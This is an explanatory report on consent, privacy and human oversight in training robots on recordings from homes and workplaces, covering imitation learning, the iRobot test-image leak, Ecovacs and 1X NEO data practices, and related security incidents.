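# Consent and human oversight when robots are trained on recordings from homes and workplaces

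## How robots learn from recordings of people, and what consent and oversight require

Companies that build general-purpose robots train them on recordings of people doing physical work, such as folding laundry, loading dishwashers, sewing and packing boxes. Some recordings come from robots that a person controls remotely, some from cameras worn by workers or householders, and some from robots already working for customers. The companies want robots that can cope with ordinary homes and workplaces, so they record there, and a camera in a kitchen also records anyone who walks through and anything left on the counter. Consent concerns who agreed to the recording and what they agreed to. Human oversight concerns whether anyone can find out what the robots learn from the footage, and can stop or undo that learning.

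### Why the robots need recordings from real places

In robotics, a policy is the software that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. A welding arm in a car factory can follow a fixed script because the same joint arrives in the same spot thousands of times. A generalist robot policy is a single trained model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements across many tasks and places. One common design is the vision-language-action model, which the AI company Anthropic describes as mapping these inputs directly to the motions of a robot arm. Google DeepMind (2026) offers one that adapts to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data.

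Such models need a great many examples. According to Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, the language model GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words), most of them already on the internet, but no comparable public stock of robot data exists. Web text can describe how to load a dishwasher, but it contains no robot actions, such as joint angles or grip. Web video shows a hand closing on a plate, but not the motor commands that would make a gripper do the same.

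Simulation avoids the problem for some skills. The newsletter Understanding AI recounts how the humanoid maker Figure had a virtual robot attempt to walk millions of times in a physics simulator, then put the resulting model on a physical robot, which walked. Handling objects requires more precision. Rivière and Denain (2026) point out in *Where Autonomy Works* that a robot can safely be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Grasping also involves contact forces, which simulators reproduce less reliably. Homes are cluttered too, and someone has to model the wet towel and the half-full dishwasher before a virtual robot can practise on them. Simulation of handling is improving, and Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, describes simulators from the chip company NVIDIA in which robots now rehearse aligning gears and connecting cables. But those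 are factory tasks with known parts, so they are little guide to how a robot would manage in a stranger's kitchen. A result from the start-up Physical Intelligence is more relevant to homes. Rivière and Denain report that the company trained a model on data from around 104 homes, and that in homes outside that set it performed nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes themselves.

General-purpose AI models can now control robots, which might eventually reduce demand for home footage, but they are slow. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on a robot benchmark called RoboLab-120 but took 18.56 seconds per inference, according to 易 (2026) in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. A fast version of NVIDIA's specialised robot model, GR00T 2, needs about 0.12 seconds to predict an action.

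### From a mug to a training example

The basic method is imitation learning: the model learns to reproduce what a person did. A recording of a task, used as an example for the robot to imitate, is a demonstration. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the whole procedure fits in one formula:

θ* = arg max_θ Σ log p_θ(a | o, ℓ)

Here o stands for the camera images at one moment, ℓ for the instruction, a for the action the person took next, and θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The sum runs over every recorded moment. In words: choose the parameters that make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, given the images and the instruction. (Many current models generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random guess, and their training optimises a stand-in for this probability.)

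Suppose a person steers a two-armed robot to carry out the instruction "put the mug in the dishwasher". The task takes 20 seconds, and the robot's computer records 30 moments a second, or 600 in total. For each moment, it saves the camera images, the angles of the robot's joints and the command the person gave next. At one moment, the gripper is just above the mug's handle, and the person's next command is to lower the wrist slightly and begin closing the gripper. During training, the model receives the images, joint angles and instruction from that moment and predicts the next command. It might predict a wrist movement too far to the left. An algorithm measures the difference between this prediction and the person's command, which is treated as the correct answer, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that command more probable. The process is repeated for the other moments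 and recordings.

A robot needs far more than one demonstration to learn a task. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of a household challenge for robots describes people teleoperating a robot through a task hundreds of times. He had expected turning a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence got robots to do both with cameras alone by adding more demonstrations.

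Two features of this process matter for privacy. First, the frame that shows the mug also shows the pill bottle beside the sink and the child at the table, though training requires neither. Second, the trained model works without the frame. The frame's influence remains in the model's parameters, mixed with that of every other recording, and deleting the video file does not change those parameters.

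### Three ways of collecting

In teleoperation, a person called the operator controls a robot from elsewhere, seeing through its cameras. This gives the most complete record, with both images and robot actions, from the same machine that will use the data. It is also expensive, since every hour of data ties up one robot and one person, and Potter notes that only a fraction of the data proves useful. The trade publication The Robot Report adds that operators cannot feel what they touch or judge depth well, so they move slowly and overcorrect, and the robot learns those habits. Collections are therefore fairly small. 易 reports that NVIDIA used about 23,500 hours of teleoperated data for GR00T 2. Xiaomi (2026), the Chinese electronics company, gathered 7,200 hours of robot data in real homes, where robots tidied sofas, sorted shoe cabinets and put away kitchenware.

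People can record training data without a robot by wearing a camera. A contributor, a person who records their own work or home for robot training, usually for pay, wears the camera on the head or chest while working. The resulting first-person video, which researchers call egocentric video, shows hands, objects and rooms but no robot actions, so engineers need a way to connect it to the actions a robot must learn. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), the paper that accompanies one such dataset, lists the usual methods: train on human video and a small robot dataset together, train on the human video first and adapt to the robot afterwards, or use the video only to train the part of the model that interprets images. The paper also borrows the idea of a "data pyramid", with web data and human video as the broad base, synthetic data in the middle and a small amount of real robot data at the top. GR00T 2 predicts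 the next camera images as well as the next action, so video without actions can still train its image prediction.

Some companies give people a robot gripper with a camera on it, or sensors to wear on their hands, so that the recordings are closer to what a robot would do. Xiaomi has 100,000 hours of recordings made with such grippers. The start-up Generalist had 270,000 hours from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces when it published *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, and over half a million by the time it published *GEN-1* in April 2026.

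There is fairly strong evidence that training on more video helps. In EgoScale, a project reviewed in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), researchers trained a robot on up to 20,854 hours of first-person video, plus about 50 hours of human recordings matched to the robot's camera layout and about four hours from the robot itself. Task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The robot hand closely resembled a human one, and the review leaves open how much of the gain depends on that. *HumanNet* (2026) found that training on 1,000 hours of human video worked better than training on 100 hours of robot data. That is ten times as much human data, though each hour of it is far cheaper.

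Companies are collecting recordings of people on a large scale. GR00T 2 used some 403,000 hours of first-person video, 17 times as much as its teleoperated data. NVIDIA holds a million hours of human motion data and has released a tenth of it, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026). The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours within two years from as many as 600,000 people, according to a second Huxiu article, *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026).

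The remaining source of recordings is robots already in use. A robot working for a customer can record its own camera views and movements. When it gets a mug stuck on the dishwasher rack and a human takes over, the recording is valuable because it shows how to correct a mistake the robot actually makes. (Some methods, including Physical Intelligence's RECAP, also learn from the robot's own attempts.) In fleet learning, a company trains one shared model on data from many robots in use and sends the new model back to all of them. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reports that a Wuhan company plans to place 100 humanoids in ordinary households free of charge, which may be a cheap way to film inside those homes. If each robot worked four hours a day and the company kept the recordings, it would collect 146,000 hours in a year, six times the teleoperated data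 behind GR00T 2.

### What household robots can do unaided

In a February 2026 survey of the field, Rivière and Denain judged laundry folding and bedroom tidying closest to everyday use. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Figure's humanoid could load a dishwasher, add detergent and start it, but it handled only larger items, not forks or knives, and the company had not shown it in a new kitchen. No robot had cleaned a kitchen from start to finish, and cooking was still in early research. Two months later, Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cited a figure from Stanford's AI Index that robots failed roughly 88% of household tasks.

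Progress since then has been quick. GEN-1 folded T-shirts 86 times in a row without help, after about an hour of robot data for the task. In November, GR00T 2 attempted 50 tasks that its robot had never performed and succeeded 40% of the time on average. It succeeded 71% of the time with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. So by late 2026 a good robot can do a familiar chore alone most of the time and can learn a new one from a few minutes of examples, which may well be recorded in the customer's own kitchen. It still fails often enough in unfamiliar surroundings that companies keep people on hand to take over.

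### The people involved

The customer buys or rents the robot, or books the service, and is usually the only one who accepts any terms. Other members of the household live with the cameras without having signed anything, and guests may not know that the robot is recording. Contributors wear the camera, so they know they are filming, but they may know little about where the footage goes. Operators see into the home through the robot's cameras while they work. Labelling contractors watch the footage afterwards and mark what it shows, although software is taking over much of this work. Xiaomi, for example, uses an AI model to write the descriptions for its largest collection. A bystander is anyone in the recording other than the customer, contributor or operator, such as a flatmate, a visitor or a colleague at the next bench.

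The Robot Report says that much of the paid work is done by people in lower-wage economies. Footage also passes from one company to another. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) profiles Memories.ai, a start-up that pays gig workers to film physical tasks and whose customers include three leading AI labs. Under data protection law, the controller is the party that decides why and how personal data are used, and a contributor to a chain like this one may never learn the controller's name.

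### What counts as consent

Consent here means agreement that meets four conditions. It must be informed, meaning that the person knows what the camera records, who will see the footage and that it will train robots. It must be specific, so agreeing to remote help with a stuck robot does not count as agreeing to training. It must be freely given, which is doubtful when someone who refuses would lose a job or a service they depend on. The person must also be able to withdraw it later. European data protection law sets much the same conditions for consent, though it also lets companies rely on other legal grounds.

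Workers can agree to be recorded without giving informed consent, as a garment factory in China shows. 易 describes a sewing worker, under the pseudonym Zhang Li, whose factory handed out head-mounted cameras and promised an extra 10 yuan (less than $1.50) an hour to anyone who wore one while working as usual. Soon nearly everyone did. They knew about the money, and many did not much care where the videos went. Nobody in the account objects or reports pressure. But a worker who does not know she is training robots has not given informed consent to it, even if she is happy with the bonus. An employer's offer is also harder to turn down than a stranger's.

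Bystanders often get a technical safeguard instead of being asked for consent. In Humaid's *EgoViz-120* (2026), a public dataset made up largely of household chores, the people wearing the cameras agreed to the recording and its publication, while the company used software to blur the faces of anyone in the background. Blurring lowers the risk that bystanders will be recognised, but it doesn't hide any voices, rooms or household habits in the recording, and it happens only after they have been recorded without being asked. Withdrawing consent is harder once footage is public. The AI company Reka has released 10,865 hours of unscripted home life under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants its rights irrevocably. A contributor who changes their mind could ask Reka to take a video down, but would have no practical way to reach everyone who has already copied it.

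Consent also leaves open whether one person's agreement can make it proper to record another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in a 2004 law review article and developed in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), offers one approach. It holds that a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. Nissenbaum describes a flow by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. Changing any one of these can turn a harmless flow into a violation. For example, a dinner guest expects the host to see her tipsy and to notice that she takes pills with her meal. If the host's robot sends the same scene to a company, which shows it to a labelling contractor and trains a model on it, the subject and content are unchanged but the recipients and terms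 are new. No norm of hospitality covers them, and the host's signed consent does not make the flow proper.

Nissenbaum treats the breach of a norm as a strong reason for suspicion, but one that can be outweighed if the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. This responds to the objection that her approach favours whatever people are used to and would have ruled out the telephone. A robot that lets a disabled person stay at home serves the purposes of a home, and that may justify some recording. It is much less clear that it justifies storing recordings indefinitely or selling them to third parties, which serves the company's purposes and not the household's.

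### What counts as oversight

Agreeing to be recorded does not guarantee people control over the footage once it has been used to train a model. Oversight is meaningful if people can see what a robot is learning, decide whether that learning is used, and reverse it.

Oversight starts with a household being able to find out what its robot stored and which clips were used for training. Many people lack even this access, and it is not enough on its own, because a list of clips does not show what the model learned from them. Generalist reports that its GEN-1 model reaches for falling objects and shakes a bag to settle its contents, although no one trained it specifically to do so, and the company acknowledges that such behaviour can be a liability as well as a strength. Finding out what a robot has learned requires testing how it behaves, which a customer can hardly do alone.

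People can decide whether robots are trained on recordings of them only if their choice takes effect before training and they can refuse without losing the robot or their job. An engineer who rejects a bad correction oversees the robot's skill but does not act on behalf of the guest who appears in the clip. With fleet learning, a decision made in one home also affects others, since a correction from one kitchen can change how robots move in all the others.

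Reversibility is the hardest requirement to meet. A company can delete a video, and it can return to an earlier version of its model, but it then loses everything else the newer version had learned. Removing only the influence of one household's recordings means either retraining without them or using machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing the influence of particular data from a finished model. If a household had supplied 100 of the 403,000 hours of human video behind GR00T 2, its share would be about one part in 4,000. Few companies will retrain a model to remove such a small share unless someone requires them to.

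## Camera vacuum cleaners: iRobot's test images and Ecovacs's training programme

Robot vacuum cleaners with cameras were in ordinary homes years before anyone offered a humanoid robot for housework. iRobot, the American company that makes the Roomba, has sold more than 50 million devices since 2002, according to Demaitre (2026), in *iRobot emerges from Chapter 11 as restructured Picea U.S. subsidiary*, though not all of them have cameras. The models in these vacuums are much simpler than a generalist robot policy, and recognise objects such as socks so that the robot can steer around them. But their training images also come from kitchens and bathrooms, and the vacuum makers ran into problems that companies with more ambitious robots now face.

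### Why a vacuum cleaner needs pictures of homes

Bao and Lv (2020), two engineers at the Chinese manufacturer Ecovacs, explain in *Ecovacs Robotics* why the company added a camera. Laser sensors, bumpers and infrared let a robot map a room, but they miss small or soft things on the floor, so the robots pushed slippers around and got cables wound into their brushes. Ecovacs wanted a neural network that could recognise shoes, wires, mats and similar objects, but its engineers found no public dataset photographed from floor level. They worked with outside institutions to collect pictures from around the world, in different seasons and light.

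People then had to label the pictures. For this kind of model, a labeller draws a box around each object and names it, and training adjusts the model until its boxes and names match the labeller's. The labeller sees the whole picture, including any people in it.

Ecovacs ran the trained model offline on the robot, which Bao and Lv present as a way to protect privacy. The robot can therefore avoid a sock without sending a picture to anyone. The company needs pictures from the home only to improve the model, so it can let customers refuse to share them for training and still sell them a working robot.

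### The leak from iRobot's test homes

iRobot collected its training pictures from the homes of employees and volunteer testers. It found some of the testers through Betabound, a website where people sign up to try unreleased products. One was a software engineer named Greg, whose account appears in MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). In December 2019 he unboxed a preproduction Roomba from the J series, which has a front-facing camera. He had tested more than 50 products before and enjoyed it. Testers like him ran the robot several times a week for several weeks, received gift cards worth $30 to $120, and had to give the robot back.

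iRobot sent footage to labelling companies, including Scale AI in San Francisco, which hires contractors around the world. In one 2020 project, gig workers in Venezuela labelled objects in pictures of home interiors, some of which showed people with their faces visible. Workers shared at least 15 of these images in online groups where they talked about their jobs. The groups were on Facebook and the chat app Discord, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022). The images included a child and a woman sitting on the toilet.

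MIT Technology Review obtained the screenshots and asked iRobot about them in autumn 2022. Shortly afterwards, iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI. The magazine published its investigation that December, and nearly a dozen people who had taken part in iRobot's data collection then came forward. It reported their complaints in a second article in January 2023. iRobot said it had notified the people in the 15 images. It did not answer when the magazine asked whether it would notify anyone else, and the testers who came forward had heard nothing from the company.

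Fradella, Grispos and Joun (2026) point out in *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* that the leak came from the ordinary process of training object-recognition software. Nobody had to break into anything, because the workers were supposed to have the pictures, and whatever controls iRobot and Scale AI had did not stop them from taking copies. Any company that shows home footage to outside labellers runs this risk, and a confidentiality clause does little once a screenshot is on Facebook.

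iRobot's chief executive at the time, Colin Angle, replied on LinkedIn that the company had to make such images available in order to train its robots. That is a good argument for using pictures of real homes. It is a much weaker argument for showing labellers people's faces, which a model that looks for socks and cables hardly needs.

### What the testers agreed to

Angle's other defence was that the pictures came from "paid data collectors and employees" who had signed consent agreements, not from customers. Eileen Guo, who reported the story, told the radio programme Marketplace that she was a little relieved, since she had feared that iRobot was training on customers' data. But the defence depends on what the testers signed. iRobot refused to show the magazine the agreements, but testers supplied copies.

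In the main document, which was about 1,300 words long, iRobot named itself as the data controller and promised to vet outside vendors and bind them to strict confidentiality. Testers acknowledged that iRobot might use their text, video, images and audio for a long list of purposes, which ended with "internal training, including machine learning and object detection". None of the agreements the magazine saw explicitly mentioned that other people would look at the pictures. James Baussmann, an iRobot spokesman, replied that tests involving labelled images had their own, more specific terms. This may be true, but iRobot did not provide those terms.

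Testers had very different ideas of what would happen to their footage. Igor, who works in IT for a bank and said he was not an average internet user, understood that the robot would film his home and that someone would tag the footage. He thought iRobot had handled the disclosure responsibly, and mentioned the sticker on the robot that warned of video recording. Another tester assumed that staff would look at the video only if something went wrong. Greg expected software to do most of the reviewing and people to handle the exceptions. Several Americans did not know that their footage would leave the country. One tester admitted skimming the terms and missing the part about third parties. The Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas*, a consumer privacy review, guesses that testers did not know people could watch and screenshot the videos, though Igor seems to have been an exception.

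So the testers knew about the camera when they consented, but most were poorly informed about who would see the images. Their consent was also not very specific, because a single acknowledgement covered fault diagnosis, market research, trade presentations and machine learning. A tester who was happy to help with fault diagnosis could not refuse machine learning.

iRobot does better on whether consent was freely given. Testing gadgets was a hobby for these volunteers, and nobody's livelihood hung on a $30 gift card. The employees who took robots home are a harder case, because their employer was asking.

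As for withdrawal, an iRobot privacy officer told the product-review site behind Reviewed's *Is my robot vac spying on me?* that the company deletes personal information within 30 days of a request, wherever the person lives. That would not reach a copy in a Venezuelan worker's chat group. iRobot also reserved the right to anonymise data and keep it for product development, and deleting a picture leaves the trained model as it was. (In a later case, against the camera company Ring, American regulators went further and required the deletion of models as well.)

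iRobot told the magazine that each of the 15 images had a corresponding consent agreement, but this does not mean that everyone pictured had agreed. The magazine describes the woman on the toilet as a tester, so she had presumably signed an agreement. A child cannot give this kind of consent. iRobot's agreement encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive, "including children", from any space where the robot was operating. A parent might be able to do that for an afternoon, but would struggle to do it several times a week for months. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, objected that the arrangement left one person to consent for everybody in the house. Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at Berkeley, argued that a controller cannot pass its responsibility on to a volunteer. These objections seem right, and better wording about labellers in the agreement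 would not have resolved them.

### Ecovacs and its customers

Ecovacs went further than iRobot by training on pictures from paying customers. A spokesperson confirmed this to Reviewed but said the company did so only with the customer's permission. *Can Robot Vacuum Cameras Be Hacked?* (2023), an article on Ecovacs' website, describes two ways of giving that permission. Customers could join a "product improvement plan" and later leave it through the robot's settings or the phone app. Ecovacs also treated contacting support as agreement to the use of images for research and development, although a request for help with a stuck robot is not specific consent to training.

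It was harder to find out what joining the plan involved. The security expert Bruce Schneier summarised the terms in *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (Schneier, 2024), published in October 2024 after Australian journalists reported that the company's Deebot vacuums were sending photos and audio back for training. He wrote that the details were in a privacy policy elsewhere in the app, which said Ecovacs could collect maps of the house, voice recordings, and photos or videos, all for research. Schneier could not tell whether the audio was for training the vacuum cleaner or a language model.

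Some of what Ecovacs told customers is hard to reconcile with this policy. On a help page, *Is the original voice recording saved on the server?* (2022), Ecovacs said it did not store original voice information. Its spokesperson told Reviewed that clearing photos and videos from the app also deleted them from the server, but the policy allowed Ecovacs to keep and use recordings after a customer had deleted them. The company may have changed its practice between these statements, or may never have used everything the policy permitted. Either way, a customer who read one of these explanations could misunderstand what they were agreeing to.

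Ecovacs (2024) revised the policy that November and listed four main changes, concerning cookies, outside service providers, transfers between countries and children's data. None was about training or deleted recordings.

eufy, a competitor, tells customers more clearly what they are sharing. Its *User Experience Improvement Program-Privacy Statement* (2025) covers only the data-sharing programme and lists video footage from cameras first among the data the company may collect. Customers join by switching on a button in the app, but a flatmate who never opens the app learns nothing from the notice.

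Ecovacs also recruits home testers, on terms that are stricter than iRobot's in some ways and looser in others. Under its *New Product Testing Program and Privacy Protection Statement*, applicants consent by submitting a form, which also counts as agreeing to have their data stored in China. Ecovacs promises to delete test data after a year, or sooner if a tester withdraws, and to delete any data it has collected about minors. Ecovacs has no procedure for asking the other adults in the home for consent, and it does not offer to remove a tester's influence from a model it has already trained.

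### When strangers get access

A company can lose control of its cameras even if its consent forms are excellent. In 2024 a researcher used a Bluetooth flaw to take over an Ecovacs vacuum and stream live video and sound from it. The OECD's *Robot Vacuum Security Breach Exposes Privacy Risks* (2024), an entry in a register of AI incidents, records that Ecovacs had not fixed the flaw despite a warning. The owner had agreed to the demonstration, but the OECD still counts it as an intrusion on the family's privacy.

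A larger failure came to light in February 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) describes how Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, tried to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned it. The servers accepted the same token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, which gave him access to their live cameras and microphones. Azdoufal did not exploit the access. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that he told the technology site The Verge, which alerted DJI, and that the company later described the problem as resolved. In July 2026, *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* (Mirchandani, 2026) reported a flaw in SharkNinja's cloud service that could give attackers access to cameras,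 home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. The flaw affected millions of devices, and SharkNinja had not yet fixed it.

The people who found or demonstrated these flaws reported them, so the flaws are not evidence of mass spying. Ecovacs gives customers the common reassurance that it encrypts everything the robot gathers, but encryption doesn't help when a server gives a stranger the owner's access, as DJI's did, or when an attacker controls the robot's own computer. The same server error with a humanoid robot could let a stranger use its hands as well as see inside the house.

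An authorised user can also use a robot to film the people he lives with. Fradella and colleagues recount a case from Taiwan in which a husband opened his vacuum's app to speak to his wife and saw her with another man through the live camera. He recorded the feed and used the recording to win about $16,000 from the two of them for infringing his marital rights. A court later sentenced him to five months in jail and fined him about $4,700 for filming private activity without consent. Living with the robot did not mean that his wife had agreed to be filmed by it.

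Police and prosecutors are also interested in household recordings. In an Arkansas murder case, prosecutors sought recordings from the defendant's Amazon Echo, a smart speaker. They could make the same kind of request for footage that a company keeps for training, though few people would think of this when they switch on a product improvement plan. The longer the company keeps footage, the more there is to request.

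### iRobot's bankruptcy

Customers' data can also outlast the company that promised to look after it. iRobot was worth $3.56 billion in 2021 and about $140 million when it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Amazon had tried to buy it for about $1.7 billion, but the deal collapsed in early 2024 under regulators' scrutiny. Shenzhen Picea Robotics, a Chinese company that was already iRobot's main manufacturer and lender, took over all of iRobot's shares in January 2026.

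Helen Greiner, one of iRobot's founders, found it "bizarre" that there had been no public outcry about the data going to a Chinese owner. iRobot's chief executive, Gary Cohen, replied in TechRadar's *'Your data is not going to leave the US'* that the data was encrypted and would stay on American servers, including European customers' data. When the sale closed, iRobot (2026) announced a separate subsidiary, iRobot Safe, to protect American customers' data. The subsidiary has an independent board of US citizens and its own data security officer, and iRobot says this separates customer data from its foreign owner.

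These safeguards go beyond what customers could have demanded under iRobot's privacy policy from before the bankruptcy (iRobot, 2024). In that policy, the company promised that it "will never sell your information", but it also reserved the right to share personal information in connection with a sale of its assets or shares, and to give access to other companies under the same owner. Both statements can be true because a buyer who acquires the whole company does not have to buy the data separately. iRobot remained the data controller under its new owner. Roomba owners who objected could ask iRobot to delete their data, or they could disconnect the robot from Wi-Fi and still use it to clean.

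The data involved was mostly floor plans, room names and lists of objects, since customers' robots sent pictures of obstacles only if the customer chose to share them. Even so, American lawmakers asked for a national security review of the sale. In the legal analysis *From Roombas to Regulators*, Overberg (2026) notes that the Federal Trade Commission had already taken a position on such sales in 2025, when the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt. The commission's chairman wrote that any buyer should be bound by the company's privacy promises to its customers. This protects customers only to the extent that the original promises did, and iRobot's promises allowed for a sale. Overberg advises companies to spell out in their privacy notices what would happen to the data in a future sale.

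iRobot's announcement about its new safeguards concerns consumer data and does not mention the recordings from test homes. In 2022 the company had insisted that the people in those recordings were not customers. If it still has the footage, it has not said whether iRobot Safe protects them.

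## 1X NEO: remote operators inside the owner's home

NEO is a humanoid robot for housework from 1X, a company that began in Norway and now builds its robots in California. It is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body in a knitted suit. Unlike with a robot vacuum, letting a stranger see through the cameras is an intended part of the service. When NEO cannot do a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to do it remotely using the robot's cameras and hands, and 1X uses the session to train its model.

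### Who has a NEO so far

1X opened pre-orders on 28 October 2025. Customers could pay $20,000 for early access, with priority delivery in 2026, or subscribe for $499 a month and receive the robot later (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). Subscribers commit to six months (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). 1X will supply American customers first and plans to reach other countries from 2027. In five days, it took orders for 10,000 robots, its entire production capacity for the first year.

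A year later, those customers were still waiting. In 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), published in April, chief executive Bernt Børnich responded to their most common question, "Where is my NEO?", by promising that some would get their robot during the year and others later. 1X was giving priority to its own staff, who were testing NEO at home. In October a headline in the Russian magazine Computerra announced that humanoids had finally arrived in people's flats, but the article described a robot on sale, not one that customers had received. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November. Deliveries to paying customers had apparently not begun by then, and it is unclear whether any had by early December. For now, the people who live with NEO are mainly 1X employees and their households, so the request for consent comes from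 their employer, as it did for the iRobot staff who took test vacuums home.

How often owners will need an operator depends on what NEO can do alone. 1X promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried it in 2025, an operator controlled it throughout as it put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded her sweater and fetched water from the fridge. Børnich told her that NEO would do most household tasks by itself when it shipped, though not all of them well. 1X has since given it a new AI model and better hands. But 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, relays a Wired report that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a video of the new hands. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, concluded in July that NEO's autonomy was lagging behind its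 hardware.

### An Expert Mode session

1X calls the remote service Expert Mode. For example, an owner might want the dishwasher unloaded on Thursday morning, while she is at work. She enters the chore and the time in the app and approves the connection. On Thursday, an operator controls NEO with a virtual-reality headset and two motion controllers. The headset shows the view from NEO's two cameras, whose wide-angle fisheye lenses take in much of the kitchen as well as the dishwasher. A ring on the robot's head lights up to show anyone nearby that a session is under way.

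The operator then steers NEO's arms and hands with the controllers and puts the plates away one by one. The work is slow because the operator has to judge everything by sight. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* compares the work to pouring red wine with both hands numb.

The session is also a demonstration for training. If 1X saves 30 moments a second, as in the earlier mug example, 40 minutes of unloading produces 72,000 pairs of images and commands. If all 10,000 robots had one hour of Expert Mode a week, 1X would collect 520,000 hours in a year, 22 times the teleoperated data behind NVIDIA's GR00T 2. Computerra describes the arrangement more critically, saying that the customer pays $20,000, lends out a flat as a training ground and finances the data collection that will make later robots autonomous.

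### What the privacy controls prevent

1X has promised several controls over these sessions. The owner chooses the settings, and 1X's software has to enforce them, either on the robot or on the company's servers.

The most important control is that an operator cannot connect without the owner's permission, so nobody at 1X should be able to look around the house uninvited. According to Robots in Life's *1X NEO by 1X Technologies*, a page in an unofficial robot directory, the owner has to approve each session separately. This control is only as reliable as 1X's security, and DJI's servers were also supposed to admit only the owner. Approval also covers only operator sessions, although NEO uses its cameras when it works by itself too, and a flatmate has no say in either case.

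Ynetnews' *NEO* describes an app that further limits access by letting owners set the hours when operators may take control, for example to keep them out during dinner or bath time. Scheduling sessions while everyone is out keeps people out of the recordings, but it also leaves nobody to notice if the operator opens the wrong drawer. An owner who stays to watch will be recorded herself.

Owners can also mark rooms as no-go zones. The Robot Report reports 1X's promise that the robot will never enter them, but Ynetnews describes a narrower rule that applies only when an operator is in control. Under that rule, NEO could still enter a marked bedroom by itself. Neither version limits what the robot can see from outside the room, so a fisheye camera on a robot in the hallway can still see through an open bedroom door.

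Blurring is meant to hide people from the operator, but accounts differ on what is blurred. The Robot Report mentions the faces of people NEO interacts with, Ynetnews the faces of anyone who does not wish to appear, and Robots in Life whole people. Software has to detect each person before it can blur them, and it will sometimes miss one. Blurring people does not hide family photographs on the wall or a letter on the table. A guest who does not wish to appear would presumably have to tell the owner, since only the owner has the app. Blurring the operator's live view does not necessarily blur the copy that 1X stores for training.

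Robots in Life also lists audio masking, which would stop operators from overhearing private conversations. The listing is weak evidence that the feature exists, because the directory's entry may be out of date. It gives NEO's computer as an older NVIDIA chip, while 1X says the robots coming off its production line have the newer Jetson Thor. Even if masking works as described, the robot would still hear those conversations. NEO has to listen to know when someone is addressing it, and 1X advertises its ability to remember past conversations. According to Koetsier, employees have put a rejected NEO head on a shelf and asked it to choose a film, and some use such heads to control their whole homes.

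### Whether owners can refuse to share data

The remaining control is an opt-out from training, but 1X's public statements about it seem to conflict. The company's FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), says that 1X uses data from real tasks to improve NEO, but that owners who do not want to take part "can always opt out". Børnich sounded stricter in his interview with the Wall Street Journal. He said that anyone who buys NEO in 2026 does so "because you're okay with that social contract", and added, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better."

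The two statements can be reconciled in two ways. In the same interview, Børnich described a sliding scale on which owners who share more data get a more useful robot, and told customers that "you can decide where on that scale you want to be". On the first reading, then, the social contract is something 1X hopes for from early buyers, not a condition of sale. He may instead have meant, as Computerra understood him, that early buyers must accept that an employee will see them and their home through the cameras. An owner could accept this and still refuse to let 1X train on the recording, but opting out would not reduce what the operator sees. An owner who wants no operator at all can withhold approval, but will then have only what NEO can do alone.

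1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) neither require buyers to share recordings nor give them a right to refuse. The terms and the privacy policy form "the entire agreement" on the pre-order, so the FAQ's promise is not part of it. (American regulators can still take action against a company that breaks a public promise about privacy.) The binding conditions will be in separate Terms of Sale, which 1X presents at the time of purchase. After 1X invites a customer to buy, the customer has 14 days to cancel and get the $200 deposit back. Because a buyer can back out cheaply at that stage, one who goes ahead after reading clear terms will have consented fairly freely. Backing out later could be much more expensive, since the customer will already have paid $20,000 or committed to about $3,000 in subscription fees.

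Customers who pre-order also declare that they have read and consent to 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which the company last updated the day before the launch. The policy is for a website and lists names, payment details, cookies and the pages people visit, but not video from robots. It does not mention operators or the training of AI models. 1X also states that it does not knowingly collect personal information from children, which is unlikely to be true of a robot in a home with children. The company will presumably give owners a different policy for the robot, or may have revised this one since, but customers who consented to this version did not thereby give informed consent to Expert Mode.

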